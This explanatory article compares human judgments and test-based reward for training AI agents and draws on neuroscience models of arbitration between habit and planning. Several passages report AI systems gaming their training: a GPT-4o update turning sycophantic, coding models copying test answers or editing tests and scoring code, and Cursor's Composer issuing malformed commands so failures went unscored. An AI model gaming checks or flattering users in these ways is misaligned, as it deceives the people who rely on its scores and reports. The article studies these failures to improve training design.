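# Weighting human judgments against measured reward by reliability: what the brain's arbitration mechanisms offer the training of AI agents

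## What are the two signals, and why does the weight between them matter?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by scoring what it does. The score is called the reward, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards actions that have brought more of it. For an agent that writes software or answers questions, developers can get the score by asking people to judge its behaviour (human judgment) or by measuring the result of the task, for instance by counting the tests its code passes (measured reward).

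Many developers use both signals, so they need a way to decide how much each one counts. Neuroscientists study a similar problem in the brain, which they call arbitration, and the mechanism that sets the weights is the arbiter. In a training system, the arbiter may be just a constant in a configuration file, but it still shapes what the agent learns. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

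### How an agent learns from reward

The survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, sets out the standard formulation. At each step the agent is in a state s (for a coding agent, the files and messages so far) and takes an action a (editing a line, running a command). It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking that action in that state. In Q-learning, a classic algorithm of this kind, the agent corrects the estimate after every step:

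Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The bracket is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value the agent now expects, minus the value it expected before. α sets how much of this error is added to the estimate. If the estimate was 0.6 and the task ends with a reward of 0.8, the error is 0.2, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.62.

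Large language models usually learn by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, but these methods still use a prediction error. In GRPO, a popular algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and the average score serves as an estimate of the expected reward. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

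### Where the scores come from

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) distinguish six forms of human judgment in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, including ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons between two attempts, and corrections of a flawed attempt. A developer can use a rating directly as r in the update. But training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers usually collect a limited number of judgments and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score as much new behaviour as training requires.

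With ratings, fitting a reward model means shrinking the squared gap between the predicted score and the one the person gave. With comparisons, Metz and colleagues use the established Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability of choice:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(β r₁) / [ exp(β r₁) + exp(β r₂) ]

The reward model produces the scores r₁ and r₂, and β expresses how consistently people pick the better attempt. When the scores differ by one point, the formula predicts that people pick the better attempt 73% of the time if β = 1, 95% if β = 3, and 50% if β = 0. The formula therefore allows for random mistakes, which happen mostly when the scores are close, but it has no term for a mistake that everyone makes.

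Measured reward needs no model of people when a program, called a verifier, can check the result. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, define a verifier that returns 1 when the answer matches the known one and 0 when it does not; for code, it runs tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that tests have "zero noise", because the same code earns the same reward every time, and that an agent cannot fool a test suite if the tests are well written. The first claim is fair, apart from flaky tests. The second depends entirely on the tests being good, and good tests are hard to write.

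Verifiers also cover only some tasks. Nobody has one for a good email or a sensible meal plan, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that open models trained on mathematics with verifiers lagged behind ordinary instruction-tuned models on a benchmark of everyday chat requests.

### One coding agent, two patches

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that crashes when a date has no day. Ten automated tests check the result, and human reviewers score it from 0 to 1. The agent produces two patches.

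Patch A recognises the dates in the test file and returns the right answer for each. Any other incomplete date still crashes the program. Patch A passes all ten tests, but the reviewers, who read the code, give it 0.3. Patch B repairs the function for every incomplete date. It fails two tests because they check for a misspelled error message, and patch B spells the message correctly. The reviewers give it 0.9.

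| | Tests | Reviewers | 50% tests, 50% reviewers | 90% tests, 10% reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Patch B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

GRPO would use the average reward of the two patches as the expected reward. Under the equal weighting, that average is 0.75, so patch A has a prediction error of −0.10 and patch B one of +0.10, and the agent learns to repair functions. Under the 90/10 weighting, the average is 0.87, the errors are +0.06 and −0.06, and the agent learns to copy answers out of test files. The patches and their scores are the same in both cases, but over thousands of tasks the two weightings produce different agents.

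The switch happens when the tests carry 75% of the weight, rather than 50%, because the reviewers' scores for the two patches differ by 0.6 and the tests' scores by only 0.2. Equal weights therefore give the reviewers three times as much influence as the tests, so a weight is hard to interpret without knowing how widely each signal's scores are spread.

The same scores could also arise when the reviewers deserve the smaller share. Suppose the two tests patch B fails have caught a real bug, a wrong date in leap years, and the reviewers never ran the code and liked its tidy layout. In this case, patch A is ugly but correct. The 90/10 weighting picks the right patch, and the equal weighting trains the agent to write tidy code that gives wrong dates. Because the scores are the same in both cases, whoever sets the weight can't work it out from them alone and needs to know something about where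 they came from.

### What each signal gets wrong

The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) described task reward as poor in information but drawn from the task itself, and human feedback as rich in information but possibly more biased. The comparison of information has held up well, but the tests used to measure reward now look about as suspect as human judgments.

The nearest real counterpart to the two patches is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for real bug reports, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They rejected some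 for style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, none of which the tests had caught. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the figure is weak evidence of what current agents could do.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write a test to validate one specific change, which makes it too strict for other correct solutions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, reports real cases like the misspelled error message, in which tests counted output as correct only if it contained typos.

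Patch A in its first version is a case of reward hacking, which means gaining a high score in a way that the people who set the score would not endorse. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces it to the use of user ratings and unit tests as stand-ins for what people want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cruder cases, in which models raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. How common reward hacking becomes depends on the training. The Qwen Team trained a coding model on test results and had a monitor flag shortcuts such as looking up the original fix online. When those shortcuts went unpenalized, 28.57% of the model's attempts passed the tests but were flagged, and 40.22% passed without a flag, averaged over three benchmarks. About two in five passing attempts were therefore flagged, even though the test signal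 had "zero noise".

Human judgment has a more visible weakness, which is that people disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where random choice would give about 50%. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, roughly the pattern that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. METR's maintainers, by coincidence, also approved about 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. That second figure reflects more than inconsistency, since different people may have made the original decisions and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks.

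Other faults in human judgments all bias the labels in the same direction. A person choosing between two answers weighs correctness, clarity, tone and other qualities, but the label records only the choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on such labels may learn to favour long or polite answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

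Agents can also exploit the process that turns human judgments into scores. The company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the responses of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training system used to discard any example in which the agent issued a malformed command. Composer learned to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a bad score for them. The fault lay in how the company turned users' responses into rewards, not in the users' judgments.

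### Three places where a weight can act

The two-patch example mixed the signals in the reward, the earliest point possible. Najar and Chetouani describe methods that mix them later. H(s, a) is a model's prediction of how people would judge action a in state s, and w is the weight given to that prediction.

- On the rewards: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + w H(s, a). The agent then learns from R′ as it would from any reward.
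- On the estimated values: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w H(s, a). Human judgment adjusts the estimate of how good an action is, and bypasses the reward.
- On the final choice: the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w H(s, a), but leaves the stored Q as it was. In another version it follows the people's favourite action with probability w and its own favourite otherwise.

Suppose reviewers object whenever the agent opens the test file to copy the answers. If their objection enters the reward, learning carries it backwards through the term γ max Q(s′, a′), so earlier steps such as searching for the test file lose value too. If it enters the value, it lowers the value of the copying itself. If it enters only the choice of action, the agent stops copying, but its value estimates still reflect only the tests, so it starts copying again if w is set to zero.

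Which place is right depends partly on what people mean by their judgments. A reviewer who calls a step good has usually considered where it leads, so a learner that treats the verdict as an ordinary reward and adds the later rewards to it counts those later rewards twice. In addition, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trainers judge an action against the learner's current level, so the same action can earn praise early in training and none later. A fixed reward does not change as the learner improves. The distinction matters when borrowing from neuroscience because models of the brain's arbitration mostly weight values or choices, whereas developers of language models mostly weight rewards.

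### Noise, lack of data and bias

A signal can be unreliable in ways that call for different remedies. Random noise is scatter around the right answer, as when a reviewer gives the same patch 0.4 on Monday and 0.6 on Thursday. Averaging more judgments of the same patch reduces it. Uncertainty can also come from a lack of data. A reward model trained on thousands of judgments of Python code and none of Haskell has little basis for scoring Haskell, and it will improve with judgments of Haskell rather than more of Python. Bias is systematic error, which more data of the same kind does not reduce.

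*ABC-Align* (2026) uses a simulation to contrast noise with bias. One set of labels comes from the true scoring rule plus random error. The other comes from an artificial teacher that makes no random errors but whose scoring rule is skewed away from the true one by an amount the experimenters choose. Given enough labels, a learner can recover the true rule from the first set, but it recovers the teacher's rule from the second.

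The expected squared error of an average of n independent judgments puts the two on one scale:

error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose a patch is worth 0.5. Reviewers' scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so one reviewer has an expected squared error of 0.04, and the average of four independent reviewers has 0.01. The tests return 0.8 every time, so their squared error is 0.09, and rerunning them does not reduce it. Precision, the inverse of variance, is 25 for a reviewer and infinite for the tests. An arbiter that weighted the two signals by precision alone would therefore give the tests all the weight, even though their error is larger than a single reviewer's expected error.

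Uncertainty might serve as a warning of bias. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes trusting a reward less where several value estimates disagree with each other or where human raters disagree. Disagreement among the estimates reflects a lack of data, and disagreement among the raters reflects noise. To connect these measures to reward hacking, Singha must assume that the gap between the score and the true objective stays within a bound that rises with them. Singha states this assumption openly, but it is a strong one, because estimates trained on the same faulty tests can all agree on the wrong value for patch A.

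In neuroscientists' models of arbitration, the brain divides control among controllers such as habit and planning according to how reliable each has recently been. A controller usually counts as reliable when its recent prediction errors are small. Can this method guide the choice of w for an agent that learns from both reviewers and tests?

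## How does the brain decide which of its controllers to trust?

Most models of arbitration in the brain concern just two controllers, habit and planning, which can put different values on the same action.

Reinforcement learning researchers call habit "model-free control" and planning "model-based control." The "model" is a model of the environment, a learned record of what tends to follow each action. It is not a reward model.

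A model-free controller stores one number, the cached value, for each action in each situation and corrects it with reward prediction errors, much as Q-learning does. To act, the controller only has to look up these numbers, but they don't record whether the reward was food or water. A model-based controller learns which situation follows each action and what each outcome is worth. When it has to choose, it calculates the values of actions by following possible sequences of actions to their ends. This takes time and memory, and long sequences leave more room for mistakes. But when an outcome gains or loses worth, the values of all the actions that lead to it change immediately.

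### Rats and spoiled food

Experimenters can tell the two controllers apart by devaluing a reward after training. In the standard experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever, which drops a food pellet into a tray called the magazine, and then to reach into the magazine for the pellet. The experimenters then devalue the pellets by letting the rats eat their fill of them or by pairing them with illness. Finally, they test the rats on the lever without delivering any food, so the rats can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something they no longer want.

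A rat that plans should press much less, because it can work out that the lever leads to pellets it no longer wants. But a rat that relies on cached values should keep pressing, because it learned the lever's value when it still wanted pellets and has not updated it since.

Rats do both, depending on how they were trained, according to experiments reviewed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). After moderate training, devaluation sharply reduces lever pressing. After extensive training with one lever and one food, devaluation makes little difference, so pressing has become a habit. But when rats can earn two different foods with two different actions, they remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Reaching into the food magazine, the action closest to the food, also stays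 sensitive. The evidence for this last result is weaker, because in the experiment the paper shows, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

Brain damage gives clearer evidence that the controllers are separate. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but don't form the habit however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, keep pressing for food they don't want even after only moderate training. So each controller can run the behaviour alone, and an intact brain needs some way to decide which one does.

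### The more certain controller supplies the value

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain should use whichever controller is likely to be more accurate. In their model both controllers estimate the same quantity, the probability that an action will eventually lead to a reward the animal wants:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum is over all possible next states, and the value of a final state is the probability of reward there. In the lever task, the planner calculates values backwards from the pellet. Reaching into the magazine after a press is worth 1, so pressing is also worth 1. Once the pellet is worth 0, the same calculation gives 0 for the press, but the cached value of the press is still 1.

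Each controller also tracks the uncertainty of its estimates. For each action, it keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the action's possible values given the experience so far. The mean of the posterior is the controller's estimate, and the variance is its uncertainty. The arbiter compares the two controllers' variances for each action and uses the estimate with the smaller variance.

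Suppose the habit system values a lever at 0.9 with a variance of 0.02, and the planning system values it at 0.1 with a variance of 0.01. The arbiter uses 0.1 because that estimate has the lower variance, regardless of which value is higher. The paper also mentions an alternative, which is to average the two values, weighted by certainty. If the weights were proportional to precision (the inverse of variance), 50 for habit and 100 for planning, the lever's value would be about 0.37. In either version, the animal then chooses probabilistically, favouring actions with higher values according to an exponential formula of the same form as the Bradley–Terry model.

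The two controllers start out equally uncertain. What happens next depends on three features of the model:

- **Use of data.** When the rat finds food, the planner's estimates change for every action that could lead there. Cached values learn more slowly, because each one moves towards the value stored for the next step. News of the food reaches the magazine entry first and the lever press only on later trials.
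- **Fading evidence.** The model assumes that the task may change, so old observations gradually lose their weight and neither variance falls to zero. The cached values, which make poorer use of the data, stay more uncertain than they would in a stable world.
- **Errors in search.** A planner with limited time has to skip some branches. The model represents this by adding variance at every step of the search. Looking up a cached value adds none.

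Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain because it makes better use of limited data. Later, both controllers have plenty of data, and errors in the planner's search begin to matter. Pressing the lever takes one more step of search than entering the magazine. That extra step is enough to give the habit controller the lower variance for lever presses, while the planner keeps the lower variance for magazine entries. With two levers and two foods, the rat spreads its experience over more actions, so data stay scarce enough to favour planning. In hundreds of simulated runs, the model reproduced all four behavioural results.

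One rule explains the effects of training, complexity and distance from reward, which is a real achievement, but the explanation depends on errors in the planner's search. Daw and colleagues chose how much variance to add at each step. Without that variance, habit would have had no lasting advantage, because the planner makes better use of the same experience. They also say they wanted a unifying explanation, not a close numerical fit.

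The model also assumes that both controllers estimate the same thing, so the arbiter only has to determine which estimate is more accurate. A reviewer and a test suite may measure different things. In the example of the two patches, the reviewers scored the repair, while the tests partly scored the spelling of an error message.

### A cheaper estimate of reliability

Keeping a full posterior for every action takes a lot of computation. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) point out in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* that such a demanding arbiter would defeat the purpose of having a controller that needs little computation. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, instead propose an arbiter that estimates each controller's reliability from its recent prediction errors. Several later papers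 reuse this model, and *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (Heo, Sung and Lee, 2021) gives its equations most fully.

For habit, the relevant error is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This is nearly the error in Q-learning, except that a′ is the action the person actually takes next, rather than the best one available, and later rewards are not discounted. The arbiter ignores the sign of δ and keeps a running average of its size, Ω:

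ΔΩ = η(|δ| − Ω)

The learning rate η sets how quickly new errors displace old ones. Dropping the sign matters because a controller that was 0.8 too high on one trial and 0.8 too low on the next would otherwise average out as perfect. Reliability, χ, turns the average error into a score between 0 and 1:

χ = (δmax − Ω) / δmax

Here δmax is the largest possible error. Suppose Ω is 0.3, η is 0.2 and δmax is 1, so the reliability of habit is 0.7. An unexpected result then produces an error of 0.8. Ω rises by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.1, to 0.4, so this single surprise lowers reliability only slightly, to 0.6. If errors of 0.8 continued, Ω would gradually approach 0.8 and reliability would approach 0.2.

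The planner gets a different measure because it predicts which state will come next. Its state prediction error in this model is 1 − T(s, a, s′), or one minus the probability it had assigned to the state that followed. If it assigned a probability of 0.9 to one state and 0.1 to the other, the error is 0.1 when the first appears and 0.9 when the second does. The planner then raises its probability for the state that appeared.

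The 2014 model doesn't simply average these errors. As Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, it counts any state prediction error below a threshold as zero. The arbiter then estimates two probabilities from the history of errors D: θ₀, that the next error will count as zero, and θ₁, that it won't. Heo and colleagues give the planner's reliability as

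χ(planning) = χ₀ / (χ₀ + χ₁), where χᵢ = E[θᵢ | D] / Var[θᵢ | D]

Each χᵢ is an estimated probability divided by its variance. When there are only two kinds of error, θ₀ and θ₁ add up to 1, so their variances are equal and cancel, leaving the estimated probability of a near-zero error. If 7 of the last 10 errors counted as zero and the arbiter started with a uniform prior, that estimate is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.67.

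*Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, on obsessive-compulsive disorder, keeps the separate treatment of the two controllers, but Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, use the running average Ω for both, with δmax set to 1. Instead of a full planner, their model has a controller that stores how often each place tends to follow each other place, which supports some of the same flexibility with less computation. They describe the average error as a convenient proxy for the uncertainty that a rational arbiter would use.

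### From two reliabilities to one weight

The arbiter now has a reliability for each controller and has to turn them into a weight. Let P be the weight on planning, so that habit gets 1 − P. In the 2014 model, P doesn't jump to a new level after every trial. Weight flows from habit to planning at a rate α and back at a rate β:

dP/dt = α(1 − P) − βP

α = A₁ / [1 + exp(B₁ χ(habit))]

β = A₂ / [1 + exp(B₂ χ(planning))]

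The rate at which weight leaves habit, α, is small when habit is reliable, and the rate at which it leaves planning, β, is small when planning is reliable. The constants A₁ and A₂ scale these rates, B₁ and B₂ set how steeply they fall as reliability rises, and researchers fit all four constants to people's choices.

This example continues from the surprise of size 0.8. For simplicity, planning's reliability stays at 0.7, both A's are 2, both B's are 3, and P changes once per trial. These constants are illustrative and don't come from a fitted model. They keep β at about 0.218.

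| Trial | Size of habit's error | Ω | Reliability of habit | α | Weight on planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.300 | 0.700 | | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.284 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.440 | 0.560 | 0.314 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.372 | 0.628 | 0.264 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.682 | 0.229 | 0.536 |

On trial 1, for example, P rises by 0.284 × 0.5 − 0.218 × 0.5, or about 0.033. By trial 4 habit has nearly regained its old reliability, but it has still not recovered more than a third of the weight it had lost to planning at the peak. The model smooths twice, first when it averages the errors and again when it moves the weight, so this kind of arbiter reacts equally late when a controller recovers and when one breaks down.

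If the reliabilities stay constant, P settles at α / (α + β), giving a fixed mixture of habit and planning. Kim and colleagues show this by setting P's rate of change to zero. Daw, Gershman and colleagues had already found that both habit and planning influence human choices (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011).

The steady state also depends heavily on the A's and B's, not just on the reliabilities. With habit at 0.6 and planning at 0.7, planning gets 57% of the weight if both B's are 3 and 73% if they are 10. Wang and colleagues note that the model has a fixed bias towards habit when the two reliabilities are equal. An A₂ of 3 and an A₁ of 2 would produce such a bias, since planning would settle at 40% with equal reliabilities and equal B's. The A's and B's in these studies come from fitting the model to people's behaviour, not from calculating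 which values would be best.

The last step combines the values:

Q = P × Q(planning) + (1 − P) × Q(habit)

If an action's value is 0.2 under planning and 0.9 under habit, and P is 0.536, the combined value is about 0.52. The 2005 rule would have used either 0.2 or 0.9. Geerts and colleagues point out that the arbiter mixes values, not actions, so a rat doesn't walk into the wall between two turns when planning gives a higher value to one and habit to the other. In a variant by Heo and colleagues, P also affects how consistently people pick the action with the higher value. This variant described their participants' choices better than the original did.

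### What the shortcut leaves out

Daw and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a value from risk, which is randomness in the reward itself. If a lever pays one pellet on a random half of presses, a habit controller that has learned this perfectly values the lever at 0.5. Each press brings either 1 or 0, so every reward prediction error has a size of 0.5. In the 2014 model, Ω therefore approaches 0.5, and reliability never stays above 0.5 for long. In the 2005 model, the same controller would be almost certain of the lever's value, because it has nothing left to learn about it.

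The planner has the same problem. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a planner that has learned those probabilities exactly still makes a state prediction error of 0.5 every time. Whether that error counts as zero depends on the threshold. The low-compute arbiter therefore measures both how predictable a controller's world is and how well the controller has learned it. In a task where only the learning varies, differences in this measure reflect only differences in learning.

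The two controllers' reliabilities are also hard to compare because a reward prediction error is an amount of reward, while a state prediction error is a probability. Dividing by δmax puts habit's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Bayesian estimate does the same for planning, but 0.7 may not mean the same accuracy for both. The fitted constants can correct for some of this mismatch on a given task, but they have to be refitted, or at least checked, when the rewards or the environment change.

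### When is planning worth the time?

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) criticize the 2005 model on different grounds, because its planner never stops working. Both controllers evaluate every action on every trial before the arbiter picks between them, so an animal built like this would gain no speed from its habits. Yet rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look one way and then the other, and they do this less after long training. Keramati and colleagues also call the variance that the model adds for search errors an ad hoc stand-in for all limits on planning.

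Their own arbiter decides whether to plan before any planning happens. The habitual system is fast and keeps a distribution over the value of each action. The arbiter uses these distributions to calculate how much the animal could expect to gain by learning an action's true value. This knowledge helps only if it changes the choice, either because an action that looked inferior turns out to be the best or because the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the next-best one. The average gain over all the possible true values is called the value of perfect information.

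While an animal plans, it gives up reward it could have earned. The arbiter estimates this lost reward by multiplying the planning time by the average reward per unit of time, and it uses the planner to choose an action only when the expected gain from planning is larger.

Suppose a rat is fairly sure that the left arm of a maze is worth 0.6. From habit, it treats the right arm as equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7. Learning that the right arm is worth 0.7 would gain the rat 0.1, while learning that it is worth 0.3 would gain nothing, because the rat would have gone left anyway. The value of perfect information is therefore 0.05. If planning takes two seconds and the rat has been earning 0.02 per second, it gives up 0.04 by planning, so planning is just worthwhile. If it has been earning 0.05 per second, it gives up 0.10 and should follow its habit instead.

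If both possible values for the right arm are lowered by 0.2, to 0.1 and 0.5, habit is exactly as uncertain as before, but the right arm can no longer beat the left, so the information is worth nothing. This is the main difference from the 2005 model, in which arbitration depends on the uncertainty of each action separately, whether or not that uncertainty could affect the choice.

In simulations of the lever task, the new model also turned goal-directed pressing into habit. Devaluation after 40 trials changed behaviour at once, and devaluation after 240 trials did not. The overtrained simulated animals later began to plan again. With no food arriving during the test, their average reward fell, and so did the cost of stopping to think. The two models part ways when an animal has two levers available at the same time. These are their predictions for which controller dominates after extensive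 training:

| Task | The more certain controller wins | Planning when it is worth the time |
|---|---|---|
| One lever, one food | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, same food | Habit or planning | Planning |
| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Planning | Planning |
| Two levers, different foods of clearly unequal value | Planning | Habit |

Experiments supported both models on the first and third rows, and Keramati and colleagues knew of no test of the other two. The last row covers the case of a rat that greatly prefers one food. The rat doesn't need to know exactly how much better that food is, so their model lets the habit form.

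The model's weak point is its assumption that planning yields perfect information. The arbiter estimates the benefit of planning only from the habit system's uncertainty and never checks whether the planner is any more reliable. At the start of an unfamiliar task, before either controller has learned anything useful, it would choose the planner even though planning wouldn't help. The paper acknowledges this and argues that the phase would be short, since planners learn fast and animals can often see how a place is laid out. It also suggests a test in which a rat is trained moderately in a T-shaped maze, then placed directly in the rewarded arm, where the food is now random or absent. This should make the planner's predictions unreliable without affecting the habit of turning. If the model is right, the rat will still use its planner.

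A developer could face the same problem when deciding whether to pay for a human review. Doubt about the automatic score is a reason to get a review only if the reviewer is likely to have better information.

### Weighing reward against effort

Planning takes mental effort as well as time, because it requires keeping several possible futures in mind. People may avoid that effort even when they are in no hurry. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool et al., 2017) proposes that the arbiter compares the reward expected from each controller in the task with the mental effort of using it.

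If planning earns 0.8 points per trial, habit earns 0.6, and the effort of planning feels like losing 0.3 points, habit should take over because the gain of 0.2 doesn't cover the effort. If every point becomes worth five times as much, the gain rises to 1.0 and planning is worthwhile. If both controllers earn 0.6, higher stakes change nothing because the gain is still zero. An arbiter that used only reliability would not respond to higher stakes in either case. In the 2014 model, multiplying all rewards by five multiplies both Ω and δmax by five, so the reliability of habit and the weight stay the same.

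Choosing a controller by its expected benefit takes into account how much a mistake matters, which reliability leaves out. But an expected benefit is harder to learn than an average error. A person who has just followed a habit sees how far off the habit's prediction was, but not what planning would have earned on the same trial. The arbiter has to estimate that difference from past occasions or from knowledge of the task, and either source can be misleading.

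Making a task more complex can shift people toward planning rather than habit. Kim and colleagues gave participants either two or four options at the second step of a task, and expected the extra options to overwhelm planning. They compared 117 versions of the arbitration model. In the version that best fit people's choices, the four-option condition doubles α, the rate at which weight moves from habit to planning. If α and β start out equal, this raises the steady weight on planning from one half to two thirds. People shifted to habit only when the task was both complex and highly unpredictable.

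That result counts against the simplest effort-based account, in which a harder problem always means less planning. The brain could still be weighing the effort of planning against its benefits. With four options, the habit system also gets less practice at each one, so planning may have taken more effort and still been the better choice.

### One arbiter for many experts

The brain probably has more than two ways of valuing an action, and adding an arbiter for every pair would soon become unwieldy. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2014), in *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation*, treat this as a general problem of inference, in which an organism must work out which models of its environment best guide behaviour. O'Doherty and colleagues (2021), in *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts*, extend the reliability account. They borrow the term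 "mixture of experts" for a system in which several specialised experts each propose a strategy and another mechanism decides how much each one counts.

O'Doherty and colleagues argue that the brain tracks how reliable each expert's predictions are and shares control according to relative reliability. They argue that it also favours simpler experts over more demanding ones, which makes effort part of the reliability account rather than an alternative to it. Their most ambitious proposal is that a single mechanism may govern many experts, including those involved in learning from other people. They are cautious about this last point, saying only that results from studies of individual and social learning "hint at the possibility".

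The 2014 equations can't be applied directly to a larger group, because they shift a single weight between two controllers. The simplest rule for a larger group would share control in proportion to reliability, so three experts with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 would get 40%, 30% and 30%. If a fourth expert were added that was a near-copy of the third, with the same reliability and the same mistakes, the two together would get 46% of the control, although the fourth adds no new information. A training system with several reward models fitted to the same human judgments would have this problem from the start, and an arbiter that checked each model's errors separately could not detect it.

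## How strong is the evidence that the brain works this way?

An arbitration model can fit people's choices closely even if the brain doesn't arbitrate. The most useful experiments therefore deliberately make one controller less reliable and test whether people rely more on the other.

### The coin game

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty ran an experiment of this sort for *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, the 2014 study that introduced the arbiter based on prediction errors. Volunteers in a brain scanner played a game in which they went left or right twice to move between rooms on a screen, then collected the coins in the last room. According to R&D World's *Pinpointing the brain's arbitrator* (2014), a reprint of Caltech's announcement, the players had explored the rooms beforehand, with a chance to learn where the red, yellow and blue coins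 were.

In some periods of the game, the experimenters made only one colour of coin worth money, and that colour could change. Each change makes cached values out of date, so habit's reward prediction errors are larger than when every colour pays. The experimenters also varied how predictable the rooms were. A choice led either to one room 90% of the time and another 10%, or to each half the time. Even odds keep the planner's state prediction errors large.

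People planned more when only one colour paid and when the rooms were predictable, as the reliability model implies. This description comes from Ding's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, which O'Doherty supervised. Lee and colleagues also fitted several models to the players' choices, and the reliability model matched them best.

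The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Activity in two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked the reliability of both controllers and the result of comparing them. The connection between these regions and areas that value habitual actions, such as the posterior putamen, weakened as the model put more weight on planning. The researchers found no matching change in connections with planning areas, and they suggest that the arbiter works mainly by suppressing habitual control.

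The behavioural result has another possible explanation, because both changes to the game affected how much a player could earn by planning as well as how reliable planning was. When the paying colour keeps changing, a player who plans collects more money than one who acts from habit. When the rooms are random, a player gains less by planning, since they have less control over where a choice leads. An arbiter that compared the controllers' expected benefits, like the one Kool and colleagues proposed, would shift control in the same directions.

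### More options, more planning

Kim and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2014 study, made the game harder by changing the value of each colour of coin on every trial and offering either two or four options at the second choice. The transition probabilities were again 0.9/0.1 or 0.5/0.5, and they switched every few trials. Participants knew that the rules might change but didn't know the probabilities. Twenty-four people took part, 22 in the scanner.

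The researchers think people planned more with four options in response to the harder task, and fell back on habit when the transitions were also unpredictable because the combined demands were more than planning could handle.

Part of the evidence for this doesn't depend on the arbitration model. The researchers scored each choice by how well it matched that of an ideal player who knew the whole game. In simulations, planners scored higher than habit learners in all four conditions, so the score is a reasonable proxy for planning. Unpredictable transitions had a strong effect on people's scores, and the size of the effect depended on the number of options. However, the researchers doubled the scores in the four-option condition to compensate for the lower chance of a match, so the comparison between two and four options depends on that correction being right. In the weights that they estimated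 with the model, the interaction between complexity and uncertainty was also less clear-cut, with a p-value of 0.039. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.)

The task may also have switched conditions too quickly for the arbiter to adjust. Blocks with even odds lasted five to seven trials, and the more predictable blocks lasted three to five. With a learning rate of 0.2, the arbiter in the earlier worked example would move only two thirds of the way to a new level of error in five trials. People may use a higher rate, or they may simply notice that the game has become random and change strategy. Kim and colleagues chose short blocks to get a clear signal from the scanner, and they expect shifts of control in daily life to be slower.

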